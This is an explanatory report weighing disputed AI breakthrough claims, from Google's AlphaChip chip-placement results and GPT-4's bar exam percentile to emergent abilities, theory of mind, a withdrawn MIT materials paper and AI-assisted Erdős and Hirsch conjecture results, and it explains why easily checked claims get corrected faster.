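Mirhoseini and colleagues described AlphaChip's layouts as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They compared AlphaChip with human designers and with RePlAce, a free program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), on five blocks. The slowest signal in AlphaChip's layouts was the least late on all five. But AlphaChip's layouts had the shortest wiring on only one block, while RePlAce's had the shortest on three, and AlphaChip's used the least power on only two. These results are reasonably good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts were "comparable", but they do not show an advantage on every measure.

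The timing results are also noisy. When UCSD researchers later ran AlphaChip nine times on one design without pre-training, the delay of the slowest signal averaged 136 picoseconds, with a standard deviation of about 30. On one of the *Nature* blocks, AlphaChip beat the human layout with a delay of 52 picoseconds against 58, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### The first critics

Some of the earliest doubts came from inside Google. In a paper called "Stronger Baselines", Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who was checking the work, and several co-authors argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts with any layout and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability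 e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T falls during the run, so the program becomes less likely to accept changes that make the layout worse.

Chatterjee's team added two kinds of change to Google's version of annealing, which then usually beat AlphaChip. Igor Markov, a chip layout specialist who co-wrote "Stronger Baselines", reported in *The False Dawn* (2023) that on 17 public circuits from 2004, AlphaChip did about 20% worse than earlier methods on estimated wire length.

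A group at UCSD led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng then tried to replicate the method. Google had released code in January 2022, seven months after publication, but not its chip blocks or its simulated annealing program. It supplied two important functions only as unreadable compiled code, so the group had to reconstruct them. In 2023 the group reported that simulated annealing, a commercial program and human designers all generally did better than AlphaChip.

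The group also found that AlphaChip's preparatory step used component positions that commercial software had already chosen, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. In the group's 2023 test, these starting positions shortened the final wiring by up to 10%, which suggested that part of AlphaChip's success came from the software it was meant to outperform.

Markov combined these findings in a longer critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, published in November 2024. He added that the *Nature* paper gave no details of the human designers' skill or effort, and that the researchers had run RePlAce on clusters of cells, although it works best on individual cells. He also accused the researchers of cherry-picking and misreporting. The evidence of weak comparisons and missing information is much stronger than the evidence of misconduct.

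### Google's objections and the second attempt

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the UCSD group had not run their method as described in *Nature*. Most of their objections could be tested. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues in the UCSD group tested those and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

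| Google's objection | First UCSD study | Updated study |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Used the model that Google had pre-trained on 20 blocks and released in 2024 |
| Too few programs collecting experience (*Nature* used 512) | 26 | 256 |
| Too few GPUs (*Nature* used 16) | 8 | 8 |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with repeats when training failed |
| Old chip technology (*Nature* used 7 nanometres or less) | 45 and 12 nanometres | Added 7-nanometre designs |

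Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. On BlackParrot, a large 7-nanometre design, Google's pre-trained model produced wiring 22% shorter than a model trained from scratch did. On MemPool Group, another large design, training from scratch failed while the pre-trained model worked. These results count against Markov's argument that pre-training on varied chips saved time without improving the layouts. On the smaller Ariane design, pre-training helped little. Google had reported that it cut the time needed for Ariane from 48 hours to six, but the UCSD group found no comparable reduction on its versions of the design.

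But pre-training did not reverse the ranking. The next table gives total wire length (lower is better) on the three 7-nanometre designs after full routing, with pre-trained AlphaChip set at 100.

| Design | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial program | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 100 | 87 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot | 100 | 82 | 69 | 73 |
| MemPool Group | 100 | 99 | 85 | 90 |

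The group tested each design in three chip technologies, for nine cases in total. Cadence's commercial program produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in all nine, and annealing did so in seven. AlphaChip did better on timing, with a smaller total signal delay than annealing in five cases according to the study's table, or six according to its text. But AlphaChip used far more computing time. On the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, it used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial program.

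The UCSD group's results on a public version of Ariane are good evidence that its AlphaChip set-up worked. The group reached a proxy cost, where lower is better, of 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, compared with the 0.787 Google had published for the same design.

The objection about computing power is harder to dismiss completely. Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap, although they used half as many GPUs and half as many collecting programs as the *Nature* team. They cite a 2022 Google paper that recommends eight GPUs and treats extra collecting programs as a way to save time. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs give better layouts. Its largest test used eight, so it can't show whether 16 would do better. Still, the method already uses 24 times as much computing as its rival, so the argument that it needs more is weak.

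The updated study's main comparison also omitted DREAMPlace, the newer program Google now recommends for positioning the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues did not use it because they wanted to test the 2021 claims. They published a separate trial of it online after reviewers advised leaving it out of the paper. Their study is therefore better evidence about the original method than about AlphaChip as Google uses it today.

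#### Starting positions and the proxy cost

The updated study supports Google on the starting positions. Removing them from the Ariane test did no harm, and the wiring was 5% shorter without them. Goldie and colleagues had also found no loss on one of Google's own blocks. They should have disclosed the step in 2021, but it probably does not explain AlphaChip's results.

The critics have a better case on the proxy cost. Among 30 good AlphaChip layouts for Ariane, the rank correlation between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40 (1 would be perfect agreement). For the delay of the slowest signal, it was 0.05. Goldie and colleagues object that the earlier study excluded layouts with a high proxy cost, and narrowing the range does tend to lower a correlation. But designers choose among good layouts, so a measure that cannot rank those by delay is a poor guide to timing. The weak correlations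 also weaken any claim that annealing is better because it reaches a lower proxy cost.

#### Commercial programs

Google also objected that the commercial program had appeared after its own research and might have copied it. The UCSD group therefore ran the program's 2019 version on the 7-nanometre Ariane. This version produced wiring 13% shorter than pre-trained AlphaChip's, with slightly worse timing. Google's paper first became public in April 2020, so copying cannot explain this result.

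Goldie and colleagues have their own evidence about commercial software, from a blind comparison that Google ran on 20 of its blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without being told which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 1 about once in 2,000.

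This is Google's best evidence, but outsiders cannot check it because Google has not released the blocks and software licences prevent it from naming the programs. An engineer might also have recognised their own layout. Chatterjee alleged in his lawsuit that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before it submitted the paper. Both accounts could be true if the tests used different blocks or settings, but no public document allows a comparison.

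### What use in real chips can show

Google reports that it used AlphaChip layouts for 10 blocks of its TPU v5e, an AI processor, then for 15 blocks of the v5p and 25 of the next generation, Trillium. It says it also used them for seven blocks of Axion, a general-purpose processor. Goldie and colleagues write that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation.

Markov suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", or using its own product even where it is inferior, on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and they say they needed a long time to win the chip team's trust. Google is unlikely to have knowingly put much worse layouts into such an important product for years, but a chip team can adopt a layout because it is good enough and saves work. Google has published no comparison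 with well-tuned annealing on those production blocks, so the deployments show that AlphaChip is useful but not that it beats the alternatives.

Google did not enter an open contest in 2023 that could have compared AlphaChip with other methods. The organisers tested macro placement on 198 hidden designs, and according to Markov, the top six teams all used traditional optimisation without machine learning. The contest penalised slow programs, so AlphaChip might have done badly even if its layouts were good.

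### How Google and the journals responded

Chatterjee first raised concerns inside Google in October 2020. In April 2021 the company gave him a written warning, partly for "making uncredible claims of fraud". In February 2022 an internal committee refused to approve "Stronger Baselines" for publication, saying that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. According to Chatterjee's lawsuit, people who reported to Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, chaired the committee. As with DeepMind's unpublished papers, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee rejected "Stronger Baselines" because it was weak or only because its findings were unwelcome.

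Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued, alleging that the company had punished him for objecting to fraud. A Google investigator said in a court declaration that Chatterjee had admitted he had no evidence for his suspicion. A judge let the case proceed in August 2023, and the two sides settled in May 2024, so no court decided whether the research was sound.

*Nature* published the 2021 paper with a companion article by Kahng, who welcomed the work and urged others to replicate it. He withdrew the article in September 2023 because he had learned more about Google's methods. That month the journal's editors added a note to the paper warning that its performance claims were in question. A year later they removed the note and published an addendum by Google's researchers, which described the starting positions and reported a result on one more private block.

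*Nature*'s editors reconsidered the AlphaChip paper and let it stand. Goldie and colleagues present this as vindication, and quote an editor who told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov considers the main problems unresolved. Readers still have no way to reproduce the paper's main results.

Markov's critique has since come under investigation too. *Communications of the ACM*, which published it, has attached a notice that the magazine is examining the article's content and disclosures. In December 2024 the editor-in-chief also invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical reply for peer review.

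### Interests on both sides

Google designs its own chips, rents out access to them and gains prestige from a scientific breakthrough. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive, a start-up that applies AI to chip design. The investment firm Sequoia Capital introduces them as the co-creators of AlphaChip in its interview *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, so they have a personal stake in AlphaChip's reputation.

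Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Goldie and colleagues complain that his published article did not disclose this job or his part in "Stronger Baselines", one of the two studies it relied on most. An April 2024 draft had disclosed both. The omission matters because Markov presented the agreement between separate teams as a reason to trust their conclusions, and he belonged to one of those teams.

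Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate in the 1990s, helped to create RePlAce and peer-reviewed the *Nature* paper. He may have wanted RePlAce to look good, but his first public assessment of AlphaChip was favourable. His group has also published findings that support Google's case, including the one on starting positions. The group's possible bias is easier to check than Google's or Markov's, because readers with a Cadence licence can rerun most of the group's tests and several outsiders have already reproduced its annealing results.

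### Why neither side can end the argument

Google can attribute academics' failure to match its results to their lack of its training data or computing power. Academics can question the success Google reports on its own chip blocks, since it may have chosen easy blocks or weak competing methods. Both explanations are reasonable, but nobody outside Google can test either.

Releasing the pre-trained model did not solve this problem. Markov points out that its training set is secret, so it could have included a public test design. That would make AlphaChip look better than it is, and since the released model still usually lost to annealing, it would strengthen the critics' conclusion. AlphaChip could also look worse than it is, because training on 20 blocks from Google's own processors may prepare it poorly for other designs. The UCSD group tried pre-training on variants of its own designs instead,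 but the results were worse than with Google's model, and training often failed on the larger designs.

Google could narrow the dispute without revealing any secrets by running its best version of AlphaChip on the public designs and publishing the layouts. *Communications of the ACM* asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results and did not receive any. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published replication outside Google that confirmed the *Nature* claims.

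Researchers are still working on the approach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with being the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but argues that methods that learn to choose each move can accumulate errors over a long sequence. The paper proposes learning the reward from expert layouts instead, so its authors have their own method to promote.

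Nobody outside Google can judge whether AlphaChip matched or beat Google's engineers on the company's own chip blocks in 2021, though the blind comparison gives some reason to think it did. The claim in *Nature* that AlphaChip beat existing methods in general was too broad when Google made it. A commercial program from 2019 and a well-implemented version of a method from the 1980s usually produce shorter wiring than AlphaChip on public designs, in much less time.

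## Other breakthrough claims checked by outsiders

The AlphaChip dispute has lasted for years largely because outsiders cannot test the program on Google's chip designs. Most of the five breakthrough claims in this section were easier to check. They concern a bar exam, sudden jumps in ability, theory of mind, materials research and mathematics. Two came from universities, one from a group mostly at Google, and one from OpenAI. The mathematical claims came from several companies and amateurs.

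### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5, a score in the bottom 10%. OpenAI was selling the model, and Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that two of the four researchers behind the exam study worked for Casetext, a legal AI company.

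OpenAI published weaker results in the same table as GPT-4's bar exam score, but they got far less attention. On the writing section of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, reaching only the 54th percentile. In competitive programming, it was below the 5th percentile.

Half the marks in the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the first half and 140 on the second. Turning the total into a percentile requires choosing a comparison group. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, so the researchers used a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

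Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, objected that most people who sit the February exam have already failed in July. Martínez (2023) posted the first version of *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* on May 18, nine weeks after the launch. The journal version, Martínez (2024), gives these percentiles for GPT-4:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
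|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the usual pass mark of 270 is at the 31st percentile of first-time test takers, so GPT-4 did better than (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. (The 48% in the paper's abstract is its chart's figure for a score of 300.) Comparing the models with first-time test takers also lowers GPT-3.5 to the 2nd percentile, so the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 shrinks from 80 percentile points to 60.

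Martínez also checked the score itself and found that GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly over 50 runs, close to the 75.7% in the original study. A bare prompt lowered this to 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5%, so better prompting would have improved on the published result. The score on the written half is less certain because the graders were lawyers without training in marking this exam, did not use its official marking guide, and compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers that had no published marks.

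Two of the original researchers, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile estimate. They considered it conservative because they had discarded some high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set students back. Neither reason addresses the objection about February test takers, many of whom are repeating the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 test takers were repeaters.

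Later models have done better on legal tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a perfect score on the American law school admission test, on which GPT-4 had reached the 88th percentile. Descrybe (2026), which sells a competing legal AI system, found that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed 13 to 23 of 200 multiple-choice bar questions.

One group of law professors avoided having to choose a comparison group by grading AI answers on the same curve as their students' answers. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 received grades from A+ to B+. OpenAI's o3 had earned A+ to B a year earlier, and by some measures GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than o3.

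The claim that GPT-4 was in the top 10% was therefore too broad when OpenAI made it, because it held only for an unusually weak group of test takers. The claim that it passed is much safer, because GPT-4's total score was 28 points above the usual pass mark. It would have failed only if the graders had overrated its written answers considerably.

### Emergent abilities and the "mirage"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose quickly. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and that even larger models might have more of them.

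Twelve of the 16 authors worked at Google or DeepMind. Both companies were building large models, so they had an interest in the idea that larger ones might gain unexpected skills. Three of the others were at Stanford, where the main critics also worked.

In April 2023, ten months after the first paper, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps might be a "mirage" produced by the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the jumps became smooth curves when the three researchers replotted the results with measures that give partial credit. Schaeffer later led the proposal for a conference track for refutations.

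Suppose five models, each larger than the last, must produce a ten-digit answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Model | Digits right | Average wrong digits per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
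| 5 (largest) | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model makes one fewer mistake per answer than the one before. But if only perfect answers count, the first three models would get about 0, 1 and 3 out of 100 questions right, and the last would get 35, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. The same arithmetic makes Tower of Hanoi scores collapse as the puzzle grows.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, even though their answers are short. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score, z = a log s + b, that rises steadily with a model's size, s, and a test that reports only whether z exceeds a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, although z itself changes gradually.

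OpenAI's GPT-4 report supports the critics on prediction. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast how well it would do on all but the 15 hardest HumanEval programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which removes much of the distortion in the table above, since log p¹⁰ is 10 log p. The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, but some abilities were still hard to predict. On one task OpenAI described, larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

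#### Replies to the mirage paper

Some jumps in ability still appear when researchers measure performance differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, compares models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On two multiple-choice tests, performance improved only once the loss fell below a certain level. This happened whether the researchers counted correct answers or used either of two measures based on the probability the model gave to each option.

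The finding restores support for the idea of a tipping point, but not necessarily for the claim of unpredictability. Loss usually falls smoothly as developers add computing power, so a developer who knew the critical level of loss for a task could estimate when a model would reach it. But the developer would know that level only after seeing a model pass it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting point, then tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. The results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. Some copies had learned something that others had not, which all-or-nothing scoring alone cannot explain. These were small models doing addition, so the result does not show how often the same thing happens in large ones.

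In another reply, Lu and colleagues question whether the abilities are new at all. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they attribute the abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If so, a large model might seem to gain a dozen separate skills because it has become better at following examples.

Partial credit is also not always the better measure. A bank cannot use a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit, so the jump from almost no correct answers to a third of them is real for the bank. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on one measure and rises smoothly on another. The answer depends on whether the reader wants to know what a model is useful for today or to predict what the next one will be able to do.

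Wei and colleagues correctly observed that large models could do tasks that small ones failed. Their statement that such abilities cannot be extrapolated was too broad, because many of them become predictable under a different measure. In their reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that some real jumps might exist and did not claim that all emergence is an illusion, which would also have been too broad. The question is still open enough that *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes both the jumps and the objection.

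### Theory of mind

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford's business school, posted a paper suggesting that language models might have spontaneously developed theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Kosinski had no AI product to sell, but the claim was bound to attract attention.

Psychologists often test children with false-belief tasks. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see inside it and reads the label. To predict that Sam expects chocolate, a child has to set aside their own knowledge and consider what Sam knows. Kosinski reported that a GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70% of such tasks, about as many as a seven-year-old, and that a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022 solved 93%, about as many as a nine-year-old.

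Twelve days later, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, posted results from slightly altered versions. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. In another, Sam could not read. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate. It therefore failed the check that Harding and Sharadin recommend, in which the answer should change when a relevant detail does. The standard tasks appear in many psychology texts, and a model that had learned their usual pattern could solve them without using the details about what Sam could see.

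Ullman argued that in such cases a few failures should count for more than a high average. People also make careless mistakes, but a slip on a long or confusing question is different from a failure on the one detail that determines the answer. The altered tests were good evidence against Kosinski's interpretation of GPT-3.5's score, although they were few and covered only that model.

Kosinski then made the test much stricter. In the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, each of 40 tasks had eight scenarios, including some in which the person's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The same GPT-3.5 model solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, similar to the performance of six-year-old children.

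This is another all-or-nothing score. If success on each scenario were independent, a model that got 82% of scenarios right would solve 20% of the tasks (0.82⁸), and one that got 96.5% right would solve 75%. GPT-4 clearly did better, but the improvement may have been smaller than the rise from 20% to 75% suggests.

A 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising when someone had accidentally said something tactless. Further tests suggested that it did worse because it avoided committing to an answer, even though it could identify the likely one.

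The same year, Gu and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, tested whether models could apply what they had inferred about people's beliefs. In one of their stories, a shopper carries a sealed can of mouldy crisps to the till. Models could usually tell that the shopper did not know about the mould, but they often failed to predict that the shopper would pay for the crisps. So a model can correctly answer a question about a person's belief without using that belief to predict what the person will do.

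The 2023 claim was true of GPT-3.5 on the standard tasks but too broad, because the result did not hold on small variations of those tasks. By 2024, there was much better evidence that language models can solve false-belief tasks. Whether solving them amounts to having a theory of mind depends partly on how one defines the term, and further test scores may not settle that.

### The MIT paper on AI and materials research

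Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper in November 2024 on what happened when an American company with more than 1,000 researchers gave its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. The Decoder reports that, according to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

A young economist can build a career on such a result, so Toner-Rodgers could benefit from it even though he was not selling the tool. He had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. Economists and governments also wanted to know about large effects from a real workplace. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service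 among those that cited the paper. Two of MIT's best-known economists praised it.

Those two economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, later came to doubt the research and told MIT. The university began a confidential review in early February 2025 and published its conclusion on May 16, nearly six months after the paper appeared. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper's withdrawal and said that the author was no longer at the university.

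The online repository hosting the paper removed it, citing concerns about the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to an editor's note in The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). In January, the magazine had run a podcast episode about the research. It asked Toner-Rodgers for comment but had received no reply when it published the note.

MIT cited student privacy laws and its own policy as reasons for not disclosing the outcome of the review, so readers know that the university rejects the data but not what it found wrong with them. Readers could not have checked the figures themselves, because the paper did not name the company and the company's records were private. In that respect the paper resembled a company's claim about its internal models, though many readers probably saw a university economist as a more neutral source.

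No journal had accepted the paper, so peer review had not failed. The newspapers and public bodies that cited it relied on a preprint, the author's affiliation and the opinion of two eminent colleagues, who later helped correct the record.

The paper provides no valid evidence about whether AI speeds up the discovery of materials, or by how much. AI may well speed it up, by more or less than 44%. The paper is still a clear academic overclaim, because it reported large benefits from AI without data that its own university would vouch for.

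### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marked each one "open" or "solved".

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the claim, since original mathematics would have been strong evidence that its model could reason.

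Bloom replied almost immediately that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Demis Hassabis, who runs the competing lab Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, but Bloom's explanation did not depend on him.

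Olson wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet" and presented them as its own, which is a little unfair. Finding a forgotten proof in an old paper that uses different terminology is useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered literature searches one of the best immediate uses of AI. The claim that GPT-5 had found ten new solutions was wrong when made, but it had found ten overlooked ones.

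Amateurs made the same mistake two months later. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university before graduating, used GPT-5.2 on batches of problems. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced that AI had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

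#### New solutions in 2026

By January 4, 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's false announcement, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier solution, and Barreto used a second AI tool, Aristotle, to verify the logic of the proof.

In January, a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 problems marked "open" and reported new solutions to four, along with old solutions to nine more. Old solutions outnumbered new ones about two to one, which shows how easily an AI search of the list could produce false claims of novelty. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

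On May 20, OpenAI announced a much more important result. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones. This time, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper to explain it. In that paper, Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Bloom was among the signatories, according to Live in the Future (2026).

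The Decoder cites Tao's estimate that about 50 Erdős problems moved to the "solved" column in a short period in early 2026, some solved by people, some by AI and some by both. GPT-5 had not solved the ten problems in Weil's claim in October 2025, but AI could solve open Erdős problems by January 2026, so the claim had become true in a general form within months.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

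On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a 57-page paper in which an internal model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns the diameter of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter is the fewest edges you can walk along to get between the two corners that are farthest apart.

In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that a shape's diameter is never more than n − d, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so its limit is three, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Santos's shapes exceeded the limit by only about 5%. Mathematicians therefore turned to a weaker version, that a single polynomial in n and d limits the diameter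 of every shape. OpenAI's paper constructs shapes whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The question matters for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The simplex method, a standard technique, moves from corner to corner of a polytope. If even the shortest route can be so long, no version that visits only exact corners can be fast in every case. Huiberts, a specialist in this area, considers the practical effect small. Real software does not follow the textbook method exactly, and the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

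OpenAI had as strong an interest in this claim as it had in October 2025, but experts accepted it within days. Huiberts wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed it because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Four days after the release, Gil Kalai announced in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that the conjecture was false. He had led a public project to settle the question in 2010. The same batch of papers also proved the sunflower conjecture of Erdős and Richard Rado, which resolved a second problem Kalai had posed. Both results are correct and needed no correction.

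### Why easy checking matters

False claims about mathematics lasted a few hours or days, while the materials paper lasted nearly six months. The difference had little to do with whether the claim came from a company or a university.

| Claim | What an outsider needed to correct it | Time to public correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the top 10% on the bar exam | Score charts from other exam dates | 9 weeks |
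| Unpredictable emergent abilities | Results from models of several sizes, scored again | 10 months |
| Theory of mind in GPT-3.5 | A public model and a few reworded stories | 12 days |
| 44% more materials with AI | A company's private data | Nearly 6 months |
| Ten Erdős problems solved by GPT-5 | Knowledge of existing papers | Days at most |
| Problem 333 solved by AI | Knowledge of existing papers | A few hours |

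A simple model explains much of the pattern. Suppose r people who could judge a false claim see it each day, and each has a small probability q of checking it and finding the error. The first correction then takes about 1/(rq) days on average. To use illustrative numbers, if 1,000 people see the claim each day and one in 500 finds the error, the claim lasts about half a day. If only five people have access to the data and they find the error at the same rate, it lasts about 100 days. Errors are therefore corrected sooner when the evidence is public, which raises r, and when claims are easy to check, which raises q.

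The model leaves out attention and disagreement. The bar exam correction took nine weeks even though the Illinois score charts were public, perhaps because few readers wondered where the percentile came from. The debate over emergence lasted longer, partly because people disagreed about what to measure. Sometimes outsiders have to wait for access, as Epoch AI did before it could test o3 on FrontierMath.

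Checking also has to be decisive. By Bayes' rule, a passed test multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(pass | true) / P(pass | false).

Suppose true claims always pass a test and false ones pass half the time. One pass doubles the odds that a claim is true, and it takes ten independent passes to multiply them by about 1,000. If a false proof had even a one in 1,000 chance of getting through Lean, a single pass would multiply the odds by that much. Scientific American writes that for another OpenAI proof, about equations for fluid flow, certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

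Some results are easy to check even without such a program. In July 2026, a mathematician posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when a formula can be reversed. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that the counterexample fitted into a single post on X, so other mathematicians could quickly check the algebra.

Fast correction may also make researchers more careful before they publish. After the mistake over Problem 333, Barreto asked other users of Bloom's site to search the literature more thoroughly. OpenAI sought outside mathematicians for its May announcement, although there is no public evidence that it did so because of the embarrassment in October.

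However, a proof checker only tests whether a proof is valid. It would not have exposed the false claims about the Erdős problems, because the old proofs were valid and the error was about who had found them first. It also cannot settle disputes over credit. Before OpenAI announced its result on fluids, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denied this.

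A certificate also doesn't show how reliably or cheaply an AI system can produce such proofs. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch result took, what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers guided the work. The result shows that an AI system can solve a famous open problem, but not how often it succeeds. DeepMind's May report is more useful for judging reliability and cost because it gives 9 solutions from 353 attempts and a cost for each, although none of its solutions was as famous.
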